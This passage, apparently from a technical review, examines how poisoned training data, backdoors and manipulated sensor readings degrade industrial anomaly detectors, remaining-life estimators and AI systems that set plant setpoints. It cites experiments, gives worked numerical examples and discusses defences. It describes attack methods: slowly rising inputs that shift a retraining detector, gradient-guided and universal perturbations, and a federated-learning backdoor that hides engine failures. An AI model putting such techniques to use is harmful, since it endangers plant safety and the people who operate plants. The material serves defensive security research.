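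| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error when a neural network rebuilds a sequence of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| LOF | How crowded its surroundings are, compared with its neighbours' | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| AE | Error when a neural network rebuilds a single record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
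| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Departure from the main patterns in which sensors vary together | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | Distance from clusters of normal records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| IForest | How few random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 0.000 |
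| MCD | Distance from a centre calculated without outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors whose scores fell most were among the best on clean data. With only 1% random injection, scores fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 for LSTM-AE, from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to about 0.335 for KNN and from 0.874 to about 0.305 for ABOD. LOF, KNN and ABOD each missed more than about 70% of the attack records in at least one setting. The score of the simpler neural network, AE, fell gradually to a low of about 0.566 at 10% random injection.

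LOF, KNN and ABOD compare a new reading with the training records nearest to it. A few attack records among the normal ones can give a later attack close neighbours, so it looks normal. PCA summarises patterns across the whole training set, so a small share of bad records changes the summary less. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder than random injection when few records were injected, but it caused severe losses for LOF, KNN and ABOD as the number grew.

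Stability alone doesn't make a detector useful. Corrupted training data didn't measurably reduce IForest's performance, but IForest missed about 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data. A method designed to set outliers aside can also be unstable. MCD does this when it calculates its centre, much as a median does, yet its performance fell nearly three times as much as PCA's. Ozbek and colleagues concluded that PCA and SVM offered the best balance of accuracy, stability and computing demands in their set-up, but they also cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning (deliberately contaminating training data) did distort PCA-based detectors.

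Feature noise had little effect on any detector. The noise was typically only 15% of each sensor's standard deviation, and it was as likely to raise a value as to lower it. The experiment did not test errors that shift the training data in one direction, such as those from a sensor that always reads low. It therefore provides little evidence about drifting sensors or records that someone has altered in a consistent direction.

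Several features of the study limit how far its numbers apply elsewhere. It used data from one plant and tuned some detectors more thoroughly than others. The researchers also gave every contaminated detector clean, correctly labelled validation data for setting its alert threshold. A plant with a corrupted history might not have such data, so its detectors could do worse. The researchers did not optimise the contamination to cause the most harm, so a skilled attacker might cause more with the same number of records.

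Splitting the records at random may have exaggerated the losses. The researchers did this for every detector except LSTM-AE, so readings taken seconds apart could end up in both the training and the test data. The injected records could therefore come from the same attacks as the test data, which would make it especially easy for LOF, KNN and ABOD to mistake those attacks for normal operation. Contamination from an older, unrelated fault might do less damage.

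### How retraining can accumulate error

Plants retrain models because equipment, raw materials and seasons change, which makes a model built on old data less accurate. But each new model can make the next one worse.

In an invented plant, software resets a pump's vibration alarm every four weeks to 0.6 mm/s above the average of the previous four weekly readings, leaving out any that set off the alarm. The vibration starts at 2.0 mm/s, and a fault raises it by 0.1 mm/s a week with no random scatter.

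| Weeks | Alarm level (mm/s) | Highest reading (mm/s) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2.60 | 2.4 | No |
| 5–8 | 2.85 | 2.8 | No |
| 9–12 | 3.25 | 3.2 | No |
| 13–16 | 3.65 | 3.6 | No |

A fixed alarm at 2.6 mm/s would have sounded in week 6, but retraining keeps raising the alarm level just ahead of the readings from the developing fault. Every reading in the table is accurate, but the retraining rule wrongly assumes that any reading below the alarm level is healthy. Excluding readings that trigger the alarm does not help because none do. An attacker could exploit the same rule by feeding in slowly rising readings.

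Limiting how far retraining can move a model breaks this pattern. If the alarm threshold could not rise above 2.8 mm/s without an engineer's approval, the fault would reach it in week 8. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) mathematically analysed a detector that scores new data by its distance from the centre of past data. They showed that an attacker can shift an unconstrained detector effectively, but that suitable external constraints strictly limit the attacker's gain. Their experiments used web traffic, not plant data.

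*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), an early study of industrial detectors that retrain on new data, suggested that neural-network detectors for physical processes resist poisoning better than models that detect malware or classify images.

Later work by the same group found more ways to poison a detector successfully. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tests whether earlier false data could make a retrained detector accept each of seven SWaT attacks as normal. All seven involved false tank-level readings, which reached both the controller and the detector. Only data that had raised no alert went into retraining. The detector examined readings in sequences, and the main tests covered four sequence lengths. With one of the two poisoning methods, six of the seven attacks escaped detection at all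 four lengths. The seventh, in which the false level changed gradually, also escaped at every length under the default alert threshold. When the researchers halved that threshold, it escaped only at the shortest length.

These tests made the demanding assumption that the attacker knew everything about the detector. Even so, Kravchik and colleagues found that a successful attack often required more false data than the original training set contained. They regarded this as a degree of built-in robustness, because a long attack gives operators time to notice it and lets normal changes in the plant undo its effect. The neural network's design also capped its output values, which limited how far retraining could shift the model.

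They found three changes that made the detector harder to mislead:

- A stricter alert threshold blocked some attacks completely, and the researchers could reduce it to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms on the SWaT data.
- Longer sequences of readings raised the amount of false data needed, at a cost of 2–4% in detection score.
- Two detectors working in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long, did better than either alone. In a test on artificial signals, misleading the pair took 62 batches of false data, compared with 8 and 5 for the separate detectors.

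All of that evidence came from recorded or artificial data, in which the plant could not react. The follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), added a simulated chemical plant with working controllers. The researchers designed four sensor attacks that forced the plant to shut down and counted the detector's alerts with and without earlier poisoning.

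| Simulated attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 |

The remaining 71 alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The simulation shuts down when it crosses a safety limit, so each case ended with a stopped plant, and the study did not show equipment damage.

In the simulation, the controllers also responded to the false readings and disturbed other parts of the process, which made the result difficult to predict. Recorded data had not shown these obstacles, and Kravchik and colleagues concluded that findings from such data do not carry over reliably to a running process. In a separate test on artificial signals, false data prepared for one type of neural network failed against a different type in all 70 combinations they tried. An attacker who did not know which detector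 a plant used would therefore be much less likely to succeed.

### Tests on remaining-life models

Ozbek's and Kravchik's groups tested detectors, not models that estimate RUL. A RUL model performs regression, meaning it outputs a number, and studies of regression in other fields show that a small amount of false training data can matter. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe their paper, *Manipulating Machine Learning*, as the first systematic study of poisoned linear regression. They used data from health care, loans and property, and also designed a training method with a proven upper bound on the harm. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, reported that 2% of false samples increased a medical model's mean squared error "to 150 percent". Neither study shows how many days off a RUL estimate for a worn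 pump would likely be.

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on machinery. It used the simulated C-MAPSS engines and a neural network that both estimates RUL and classifies faults. Four simulated operators trained the network by federated learning. Each trained on its own data and sent only the model's parameters to a central server, which combined them. In the most worrying test, one dishonest operator corrupted its training data to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a particular pattern.

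The backdoor was designed to mask failures and did so in 94.9% of attempts when the server simply averaged the operators' contributions. Accuracy on ordinary test data did not change significantly. A plant with a clean test set would therefore have missed this problem too, because the test would not contain the pattern that triggers the backdoor. A cruder attack, in which one operator sent distorted parameters, raised the typical RUL error to about 84 cycles, large enough for a routine accuracy check to reveal.

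Mitra and colleagues also tested defences. Krum, which selects the contribution most similar to the others, cut the backdoor's success rate to about a tenth. When two of the four operators colluded, Krum still worked, but defences based on medians and trimmed averages failed completely. Letting each operator keep its own final layers gave no protection by itself, but combining this with Krum reduced the success rate to 2.8% with a small loss of accuracy.

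Krum has the same drawback as the median-based vibration alarm. If an honest operator's engines develop an unusual fault, the operator's contribution may differ from the others, and Krum could discard the only evidence of that fault as an outlier. Mitra and colleagues also warn that Krum would probably not stop an attacker who adapted to it.

Their study is close to the case of a corrupted historian but does not match it. The 94.9% describes the network's fault classification, not the error in its RUL estimate, and the backdoor needs a trigger in the live readings as well as false training data. Mitra and colleagues found that almost all earlier federated studies of engine life had assumed honest participants, and that the two exceptions, both from 2026, each tested a single type of attack. No published experiment appears to have corrupted a plant's historian or maintenance records, trained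 a RUL model on them, and measured how many days late the resulting repairs would be.

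## How manipulated sensor values shift an estimate of remaining life

Sensor readings manipulated at runtime can distort the estimate even if the model was trained on accurate records. The size of the error depends on how much each reading affects the estimate and how many readings are false.

### From a window of readings to one number

A model that estimates remaining useful life (RUL) usually takes in a window of the most recent readings from every sensor. Researchers using NASA's simulated C-MAPSS engines often keep 14 of the 21 sensors and drop the other seven, whose values hardly change. With a window of 80 cycles, each estimate then uses 14 × 80 = 1,120 numbers.

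Software first puts the sensor readings on the same scale, because a shaft speed of 9,000 revolutions per minute would otherwise outweigh a ratio of 8.4. A common method converts each sensor's lowest training reading to 0 and its highest to 1. A neural network then multiplies the scaled readings by the weights it learned in training, adds the results and repeats the process through several layers. The last layer outputs the estimated number of cycles left.

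A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides short filters along the window to detect patterns such as a rise over a few cycles. Long short-term memory (LSTM) and gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks process the window one cycle at a time and keep a running memory of earlier cycles. In all three, the window moves forward one cycle for each new estimate, adding the newest readings and dropping the oldest.

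### How small changes add up

For small alterations, the change in the estimate is roughly a weighted sum:

change in estimate ≈ S₁ × δ₁ + S₂ × δ₂ + … + Sₙ × δₙ.

Here δᵢ is the change in reading *i*, and Sᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that reading, meaning how much the estimate changes when the reading rises by one unit.

In the invented compressor plant, suppose a model uses the bearing's temperature, which normally lies between 60 and 80 °C, and its vibration, which normally lies between 1.5 and 3.5 mm/s. The estimate falls by 3 days for each extra degree and by 30 days for each extra mm/s. The worn bearing really measures 74 °C and 2.9 mm/s, and the model correctly estimates 10 days. Someone then alters the readings to 70 °C and 2.3 mm/s:

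change in estimate ≈ (−3) × (−4) + (−30) × (−0.6) = 12 + 18 = 30 days.

The estimate becomes 40 days, well above the 14 at which the planners would order a new bearing.

Neither false reading would trigger a range check, because a sensor's normal range has to cover both new and worn bearings. A false reading can therefore move a long way towards "new" and stay within that range. Raising both readings by the same amounts would instead cut a healthy bearing's estimate by 30 days and could cause a false alarm. If the temperature fell by 4 degrees while the vibration rose by 0.4 mm/s, their effects on the estimate would cancel.

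The sum is only an approximation, because the sensitivities themselves change as the readings move. It does explain why tiny alterations can matter when there are many of them. Suppose, again hypothetically, that each of the 1,120 numbers in an engine's window has a sensitivity of 5 cycles across its full scale. If every number moves by 1% of the scale, each in the direction that raises the estimate, the total is

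1,120 × 5 × 0.01 = 56 cycles.

If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical result is only

√1,120 × 5 × 0.01 ≈ 1.7 cycles.

An attacker who knows the sensitivities can therefore do far more than one who adds random noise of the same size.

### Random noise on three sensors

In an early demonstration, Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) trained a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU on C-MAPSS engine data. They then added either random noise or a constant amount to the readings from three of the 21 sensors, two for temperature and one for pressure, on 37 test engines. An attacker would have needed only the ability to change those three sensors' data, without any knowledge of the model.

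They measured the damage by the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight:

RMSE = √(average of (estimated RUL − true RUL)²).

Continuous random noise raised the CNN's RMSE from 7.50 to 139.15 cycles and the GRU's from 5.36 to 43.8. The estimates of remaining life jumped upward, which would suppress maintenance.

The researchers also altered the readings for only 20 cycles, and the estimate took more than 45 cycles to recover. The delay comes from the input window: with a window of *L* cycles, a false reading keeps influencing estimates until *L* newer readings have arrived. The CNN's window was 100 cycles long and the other two networks' windows were 80. In a simple model that gave all 80 cycles equal weight, 20 false cycles would fill a quarter of the window. They would all stay there for another 60 cycles after the alteration stopped, then drop out one by one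 over the next 20. Real networks weight some positions more than others, so their estimates may recover sooner, but the input can contain false readings until the whole window has passed.

A technician who tests the sensor during that period will find it working correctly, even though the estimate is still wrong. The evidence of manipulation is in the stored readings. A shorter window drops the manipulated readings sooner but gives the model less history for detecting slow wear.

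### Whether so large an effect is credible

Mode and colleagues reported an alteration of 0.01% to 0.05%. The table treats the upper figure as a share of the reading and compares it with the ordinary spread in the training records of FD001, the simplest C-MAPSS set. Temperatures are in degrees Rankine, an absolute scale whose degrees are the same size as Fahrenheit degrees.

| Altered sensor | Average reading | 0.05% of the average | Standard deviation | Alteration in standard deviations |
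|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature after the low-pressure compressor | 642.7 °R | 0.32 °R | 0.50 °R | 0.64 |
| Temperature after the low-pressure turbine | 1,408.9 °R | 0.70 °R | 9.0 °R | 0.08 |
| Pressure after the high-pressure compressor | 553.4 psi | 0.28 psi | 0.89 psi | 0.31 |

The same small percentage change is therefore noticeable on the first sensor and minute on the second. Even without an attack, the turbine temperature in the first training engine changes by 1 to 4 degrees from one cycle to the next over the first five cycles. A model that estimates RUL to within about 7 cycles must tolerate noise of that size.

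The reported error is also hard to reconcile with the range of correct answers. The true RUL of the 100 engines in the FD001 test set runs from 7 to 145 cycles. A constant prediction of 76 cycles would never be wrong by more than 69 cycles, half the CNN's reported RMSE.

The sensitivity relation gives a rough idea of how sensitive the CNN would have to be for the estimate to change by 139 cycles. Even if all three sensors moved by the full 0.05% at every cycle, in the most harmful directions, they would shift by only about 10%, 1% and 4% of their range in the training records. If the CNN were equally sensitive to all three, moving one sensor across its full range would have to change the estimate by about 900 cycles, more than twice the life of the longest-lived training engine (362 cycles).

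A very fragile model could behave like this. Some engine sensors normally rise and fall together, and a network can learn very large sensitivities to them, with opposite signs, that cancel on ordinary data. Altering only one of those sensors would break the cancellation. A steady offset also doesn't average out over 100 cycles as ordinary noise does. Because RMSE squares the errors, just one of the 37 estimates being wrong by about 850 cycles would be enough to produce an RMSE of 139.

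The same group's next experiment makes that explanation less likely. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) used the model's sensitivities to choose the most harmful changes. They again tested a CNN with a 100-cycle window on 37 engines. Their strongest main test raised the CNN's RMSE by 394%, from 7.92 to about 39 cycles, less than a third of the figure for random noise. The GRU's RMSE reached about 31 cycles, also below the 43.8 from random noise. Guided changes to many sensors should do more harm than random changes to three, unless the random changes were much larger than stated.

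A misplaced factor of 100 could explain the figure of 139. If 0.01 to 0.05 were fractions of the reading rather than percentages, the first temperature would move by as much as 32 degrees, or 64 standard deviations, and almost any model would fail. This is conjecture, but the 2019 paper does contain at least one reporting error, since its discussion swaps the CNN's results for the continuous and 20-cycle alterations. The figure is better read as a sign of a fragile model or a reporting problem than as the error a plant should expect from 0.05% noise. The slow recovery is more trustworthy because it follows from the length of the window, regardless of the size of the noise.

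### Alterations chosen with knowledge of the model

Mode and Hoque tested two methods of altering the normalised sensor readings. The one-step method shifts every reading by a set amount in the direction that increases the model's error. The repeated method takes many smaller steps within the same limit and recalculates the direction after each one.

They also built alterations on one network and tried them on another, to represent an attacker who cannot see the plant's model and trains a substitute. The first four columns of figures below are RMSEs in cycles. Those for the direct attacks are calculated from the percentage increases in the paper.

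| Network under attack | No attack | One-step method | Repeated method | Repeated method, built on a different network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 26.2 | 39.1 | 30.5 to 31.1 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 19.5 to 28.5 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 18.7 to 24.1 |

The attack kept most of its effect with the substitute. In the poisoning tests by Kravchik and colleagues, however, false data did not carry over between network types. The two kinds of attack are not directly comparable, and the attacker had an advantage with the engine networks because all three had learned from the same engines. An attacker without records from the target plant, or from very similar machines, might do worse.

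Mode and Hoque limited each change to 0.3 on the normalised scale and called the results stealthy because altered readings often stay within the sensor's limits. How stealthy they are depends on the scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, a reading can move by 30% of its range, which an engineer might well notice on a graph even if the reading passes every range check. If the scale is in standard deviations, a change of 0.3 is much harder to see. With the limit raised to 1.2, the GRU's RMSE reached 53.67 under the repeated method.

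### One alteration for many inputs

To calculate a new alteration for every window, an attacker must read the live data continuously. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) asked whether one fixed pattern, prepared in advance, could work on any engine at any time. Their method adjusts a pattern across many sample windows until it raises the estimate for most of them.

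The test used FD001 with 14 sensors and an 80-cycle window. Each sensor value could move by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 0.03 degrees for the compressor temperature in the earlier table. An attack counted as successful when the model's estimate was more than 10% above the true remaining useful life.

| Network under attack | Pattern built on | Share of estimates more than 10% too high | Average percentage error |
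|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No attack | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.1% | 46.7% |
| GRU | No attack | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.3% | 44.2% |

In the rows without an attack, more than a quarter of the LSTM's estimates already met the test for being fooled. The pattern raised the share of fooled estimates by about 58 percentage points for the LSTM and 61 for the GRU. An average error of 48% would be about 14 cycles for an engine with 30 cycles left. The percentage errors cannot be converted to an average number of cycles, because the same error in cycles is a much larger percentage near the end of an engine's life.

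Unlike the 2019 result, this one easily fits the sensitivity relation. Each change is tiny, but all 1,120 shift the estimate in the same direction. The pattern also worked almost as well on the network it was not built for.

Basak and colleagues used networks that the previous group had already trained, so their result is not fully independent of the earlier work. Together, the two papers repeatedly test a few closely related models on one simulated fleet, so they do not show how common this weakness is among RUL models in general.

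The fixed pattern would also be difficult to apply at the sensors, because it contains a separate value for each of the 80 positions in the window. Each reading moves back one position every cycle, so the pattern would require a different alteration to it each time, but someone who falsified readings at the sensor could set each value only once. The pattern therefore suits an attacker who can alter the whole window just before it enters the model. The published figures do not show how much of the effect would remain if the readings were falsified at the sensors instead. In a plant, altering the assembled window would falsify only the AI system's copy of the data.

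### Raising and lowering the estimate

An RMSE does not show whether estimates of remaining life rose, which can suppress warnings, or fell, which can cause false alarms. The random noise in the 2019 experiment raised estimates, and Basak and colleagues designed their pattern to do the same. Mode and Hoque tried to cause large errors in either direction and produced both. They describe a CNN estimate that fell from 132 to 97 under the one-step method and to 78 under the repeated one. Their example of a raised estimate, from 125 to 176 and 250, is less reliable because the engine numbers do not match and the percentages they give, 14% and 20%, are far lower than those figures imply. Suppression is clearer in a single engine whose GRU estimate stayed almost level until cycle 104 under the one-step method and cycle 129 under the repeated one, so a maintenance engineer watching it would have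 seen little sign of wear.

Later work suggests that some models' estimates are much easier to push down than up. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) trained a different LSTM on FD001, with a 30-cycle window and RUL capped at 125 cycles. For each test window, they calculated how far an attacker could move the estimate. The median was 67.0 cycles downward and 8.8 upward. They also fitted a single fixed pattern to cause as much error as possible, and it mainly caused false alarms.

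The cap probably explains part of the difference. The model's training labels never exceeded 125, so its estimate for a healthy engine is already near that ceiling and has little room to rise. Many of the test windows come from healthy engines, which lowers the median upward shift.

Despite that median, with no monitor in place, an attacker could raise the estimate far enough to cancel maintenance in 22.1% of the cases in which an engine was close to failure. Cancelling maintenance was the less common result on this model, but it required a large error. Under the experiment's maintenance rule, the estimate had to reach about 88 cycles for an engine with fewer than 25 left.

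### What the attacker must know and control

The experiments assume very different attackers, and the ones with the most convincing results generally assume the most capable attackers.

| Experiment | Knowledge of the model | Control over the readings | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, Calyam and Hoque | None | Three sensors, continuously or for 20 cycles | Up |
| Mode and Hoque | The full model, or a substitute trained on the same engines | The varying sensors, with a new calculation for each window | Up and down |
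| Basak and colleagues | The full model or a substitute, needed only to prepare the pattern | 14 sensors across the whole window | Up |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, strongest attacker | The full model and any alert thresholds | The whole window, with a new calculation each time | Mostly down |

The random-noise attacker is the easiest to imagine in a real plant, since three sensors might share one cable or data connection, but the experiment that tested it has the least credible numbers. The other experiments assume an attacker who can control most of a machine's sensors at once or reach the point where software assembles the window. Sending a few sensors' readings to the model by a separate route would break that assumption, although none of these experiments measured how much it would help.

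Because all four studies used recorded data, none measured a late repair. Mode and Hoque's attacker wanted to bring maintenance forward or delay it, but their study did not include a maintenance planner, who might have questioned an estimate that jumped by 50 cycles overnight.

### Training the model on altered readings

Adversarial training is meant to make a model less sensitive to manipulation. Engineers alter copies of the training windows, label each with the correct RUL and add them to the training data. The model then learns to give nearly the same estimate for the true and altered versions, which lowers its sensitivity in the directions of those alterations.

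Arunkumar and colleagues cite two groups that applied the idea to industrial data. Siddique and colleagues used an approximate form of it against several attack methods, and Gungor and colleagues combined it with outlier detection. Arunkumar and colleagues ran their own test on FD001 and counted how often an attack made the system order immediate maintenance for a healthy engine.

| Model and attack | Share of healthy windows with a false alarm |
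|---|---|
| Ordinary model, fixed pattern | 70.2% |
| Adversarially trained model, same fixed pattern | 3.7% |
| Adversarially trained model, attack recalculated against it | 48.5% |

The training worked well against a pattern prepared for the original model, but much less well against an attacker who could study the new model. It therefore helps most where the plant can keep its model secret and an attacker has to rely on a substitute. However, the experiment did not test a substitute trained the same way.

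Adversarial training also raised the RMSE on unaltered test data from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles, a small loss of accuracy for these engines. The sensitivity relation plausibly explains this loss. Early wear also appears as small changes in several sensors, so a model that reacts less to false changes may react less to real ones. All three percentages in the table are for false alarms on healthy engines, so they do not measure how well adversarial training prevents suppression on an engine that is about to fail.

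## How false readings change operating recommendations and setpoints

False readings can also distort the advice or commands an AI system gives for running a process. How far the error gets depends on whether the system's output goes to an operator, to a controller as a setpoint, or directly to a valve or motor.

### The AI advises an operator

Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that helps operators at two gas power plants trace the plants' control logic. Fixed software searches the logic, and a large language model (LLM) explains the result in words. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) describes a model that predicts how ammonium and other substances would change under different setpoint plans, so operators can compare the plans before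 changing anything. In both cases, a person makes any changes to the plant.

In an invented example, a model recommends 5 m³/h of cooling water for each degree that a vessel is above 70 °C:

recommended cooling = 5 × (reported temperature − 70).

The vessel is at 88 °C, so it needs 5 × 18 = 90 m³/h. But the sensor reports 84 °C, so the model recommends 5 × 14 = 70 m³/h, which is 22% too little. The model applied its rule correctly, so an engineer who checked the calculation would find no mistake.

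The operator is the main safeguard here, but whether they can catch the error depends largely on what their own screen shows. If only the AI's copy of the data is false, the screen shows 88 °C and the operator can see that the advice does not fit. If the sensor itself reads low, the screen also shows 84 °C, and the operator needs a second thermometer or has to notice that the vessel is behaving oddly.

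Later readings can undo part of the error. Suppose the vessel had been steady at 88 °C with 90 m³/h of cooling, and each extra m³/h lowers its final temperature by 0.2 °C. If the operator cuts the flow to 70 m³/h and leaves it there, the vessel warms to 92 °C. If the operator follows each new recommendation instead, the recommended flow rises with the temperature and the vessel settles at 90 °C with 80 m³/h, so the sensor's 4-degree error raises the vessel's temperature by only 2 degrees.

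An assistant may catch some false readings. In a trial described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), an LLM flagged negative flow rates and temperatures in an impossible order, and warned the operators. This kind of check would miss a reading of 84 °C in place of 88 °C, because the false value is physically possible. Missing readings are easier to handle than false ones because the loss is visible. In the wastewater study, the longest loss of several sensors raised the model's error by 6.3% for ammonium and 9.6% for nitrate.

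### The AI sends setpoints to a controller

Data-centre operators already use learned models to tune cooling setpoints at very large sites, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). The controller carries out each change without anyone having to approve it.

If the false reading reaches only the AI system, the controller offers no protection, because it carries out a wrong setpoint the same way it carries out a correct one.

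Two sensors that disagree can also cause trouble, even when nobody has falsified their readings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a home heating and cooling trial in which one of the AI systems used reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns from experience which actions earn the best score. The RL system could act only through the thermostat's setpoint. It used the temperature of the air returning from the house, while the thermostat used its own coarser sensor and often stopped the equipment early. Energy use fell below the RL system's predictions, and the system kept learning from misleading data.

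If the AI and the controller share the false sensor, the result follows from how the controller works. Many industrial controllers have integral action, which means that they add up the error over time:

error = setpoint − reported value

new integral term = old integral term + constant × error.

The integral term keeps moving the valve for as long as any error remains. The process can therefore settle only when the error is zero, which means that the reported value equals the setpoint. The reported value is the true value plus the sensor's bias, so at steady state

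true value = setpoint − bias.

If the setpoint is 80 °C and the sensor reads 4 °C low, the bias is −4 °C and the process settles at 80 − (−4) = 84 °C. The controller's tuning affects how fast the process reaches 84 °C but not the final temperature. The process will not reach 84 °C if the valve hits its limit first, and it may settle slightly off 84 °C if the controller does not respond to very small errors.

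Integral action passes all of the sensor's error to the process, compared with half in the advisory example. It also makes the faulty sensor look healthy, because the sensor now reads a steady 80 °C. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* reports this effect in building ventilation data. One physics-based check on a biased air-temperature sensor scored between 0.33 and 0.53, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

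An AI system can add a second error to the first. Suppose the vessel's upper limit is 85 °C. The AI system calculates a margin of 5 degrees from the reported 80 °C and raises the setpoint to 82 °C to save cooling water. The real margin is 1 degree, so the 2-degree increase takes the vessel to 86 °C.

A permitted range for setpoints may not prevent this. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated chemical plant in which LLM agents adjust the setpoints of ordinary controllers. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and the agents may choose any pressure setpoint from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. One of the simulated faults makes the pressure sensor read 1.2 bar low. By the relation above, a setpoint of 3.0 bar would then drive the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, and the permitted range would correspond to true pressures of 3.7 to 4.6 bar. The first pressure interlock, an automatic protective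 action, operates at 4.0 bar, so only setpoints below 2.8 bar would keep the reactor under it.

In that plant, the interlocks use the true pressure, so the false sensor reading cannot disable them. A safety instrumented system that relied on the same faulty sensor would fail when the sensor did.

Some designs simulate a proposed change before applying it. The design in *From Detection to Action* (2026) hands control to the safety system if the agents cannot find a safe plan in time. A simulation can catch a setpoint that is within the allowed range but that the plant cannot reach, for example because the cooling is already at its maximum. However, if the simulation starts from a false temperature, it tests the change under conditions that differ from those in the real plant.

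### The AI drives the equipment directly

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a deployed system in which an RL agent positions the chilled-water valves of a building's cooling units. Every five minutes, one component forecasts each room's temperature, the agent chooses the valve positions, and a third component estimates whether the choice helped. A false room temperature changes the valve position itself at the next cycle. If the same sensor supplied all three components, the false reading would also distort the estimate of whether the action worked.

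No simple formula gives the temperature where the process would end up, so engineers have to find it by testing. A learned agent does not necessarily have integral action, so the process may settle at the setpoint minus the bias, settle somewhere else, or never settle.

With no separate controller to correct the agent and little time for a person to step in, fixed limits have to provide most of the protection. The system in *From Data to Valves* restricts the agent's actions with a safety envelope. Such limits protect against false readings only if they do not depend on those readings. A rule that opens the valve fully above 28 °C will not help if the sensor is stuck at 22 °C, but a rule that keeps the valve at least 20% open will still work.

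### What AI adds to an old control problem

The example of the vessel at 84 °C does not depend on AI. Cary and Cebul call this kind of interference indirect manipulation, meaning that false data leads a controller or operator to issue harmful commands. In their example, a pipeline controller raises the pressure because its pressure readings are false. Control engineers have studied such attacks for years, including on real equipment. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) used a small teaching rig with a controlled temperature, because theoretical results might not hold with real data.

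AI increases the number of sensors whose false readings can affect a process. A simple controller for a vessel's temperature uses one reading, so a false humidity or flow value elsewhere in the plant cannot move its valve. An AI system that chooses the temperature setpoint may use dozens of readings, and a false value in any of them can affect the vessel. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) makes a similar point about chemical processes, which depend more on accurate data when their control is data-driven.

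A learned model's response to a false reading is also harder to predict. Engineers can calculate what an ordinary controller will do, but a learned model may behave strangely in conditions that its training data did not cover. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a building experiment in which an RL agent trained on about a month of winter data shut off the cooling on a much warmer day in March, although the room was above its setpoint. The paper attributes this to the unfamiliar weather, not to a faulty sensor. A false outdoor temperature reading could give a model equally unfamiliar inputs on an ordinary day.

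LLM assistants add a further difficulty because they give reasons for their recommendations. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from LLMs, warns that a correct diagnosis can still lead to an action that relies on invalid evidence. An operator who agrees with the diagnosis may not check the readings behind the action.

### Quantities that nobody measures directly

Some of the values an AI system uses come from soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity from other measurements, usually because measuring it directly is slow or impractical. *Ensemble‐based adaptive soft sensor for fault‐tolerant biomass monitoring* gives the example of the amount of living cells in a fermentation tank. Measuring this amount directly takes several days, but a model can estimate it continuously from the cloudiness of the liquid and the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the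 exhaust gas.

If one of those inputs is false, the estimate is usually false too, and the size of the error depends on how heavily the model relies on that input. *Challenges in the Development of Soft Sensors for Bioprocesses* describes software that detects the faulty input and replaces it with a reconstructed value. Without such a correction, the error may persist. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), new laboratory samples and retraining can take hours or days, and meanwhile the biased estimate can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

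*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) explains that engineers sometimes use a soft sensor as the measuring device in a control loop. The shared-sensor relation then applies to the soft sensor's estimate. If the estimated concentration is 2% too low and the controller has integral action, the true concentration settles 2% too high.

One false input can also spread to several recommendations. In another invented plant, software calculates the heat that cooling water removes from a reactor:

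heat removed (kW) = 1.16 × flow (m³/h) × temperature rise (°C).

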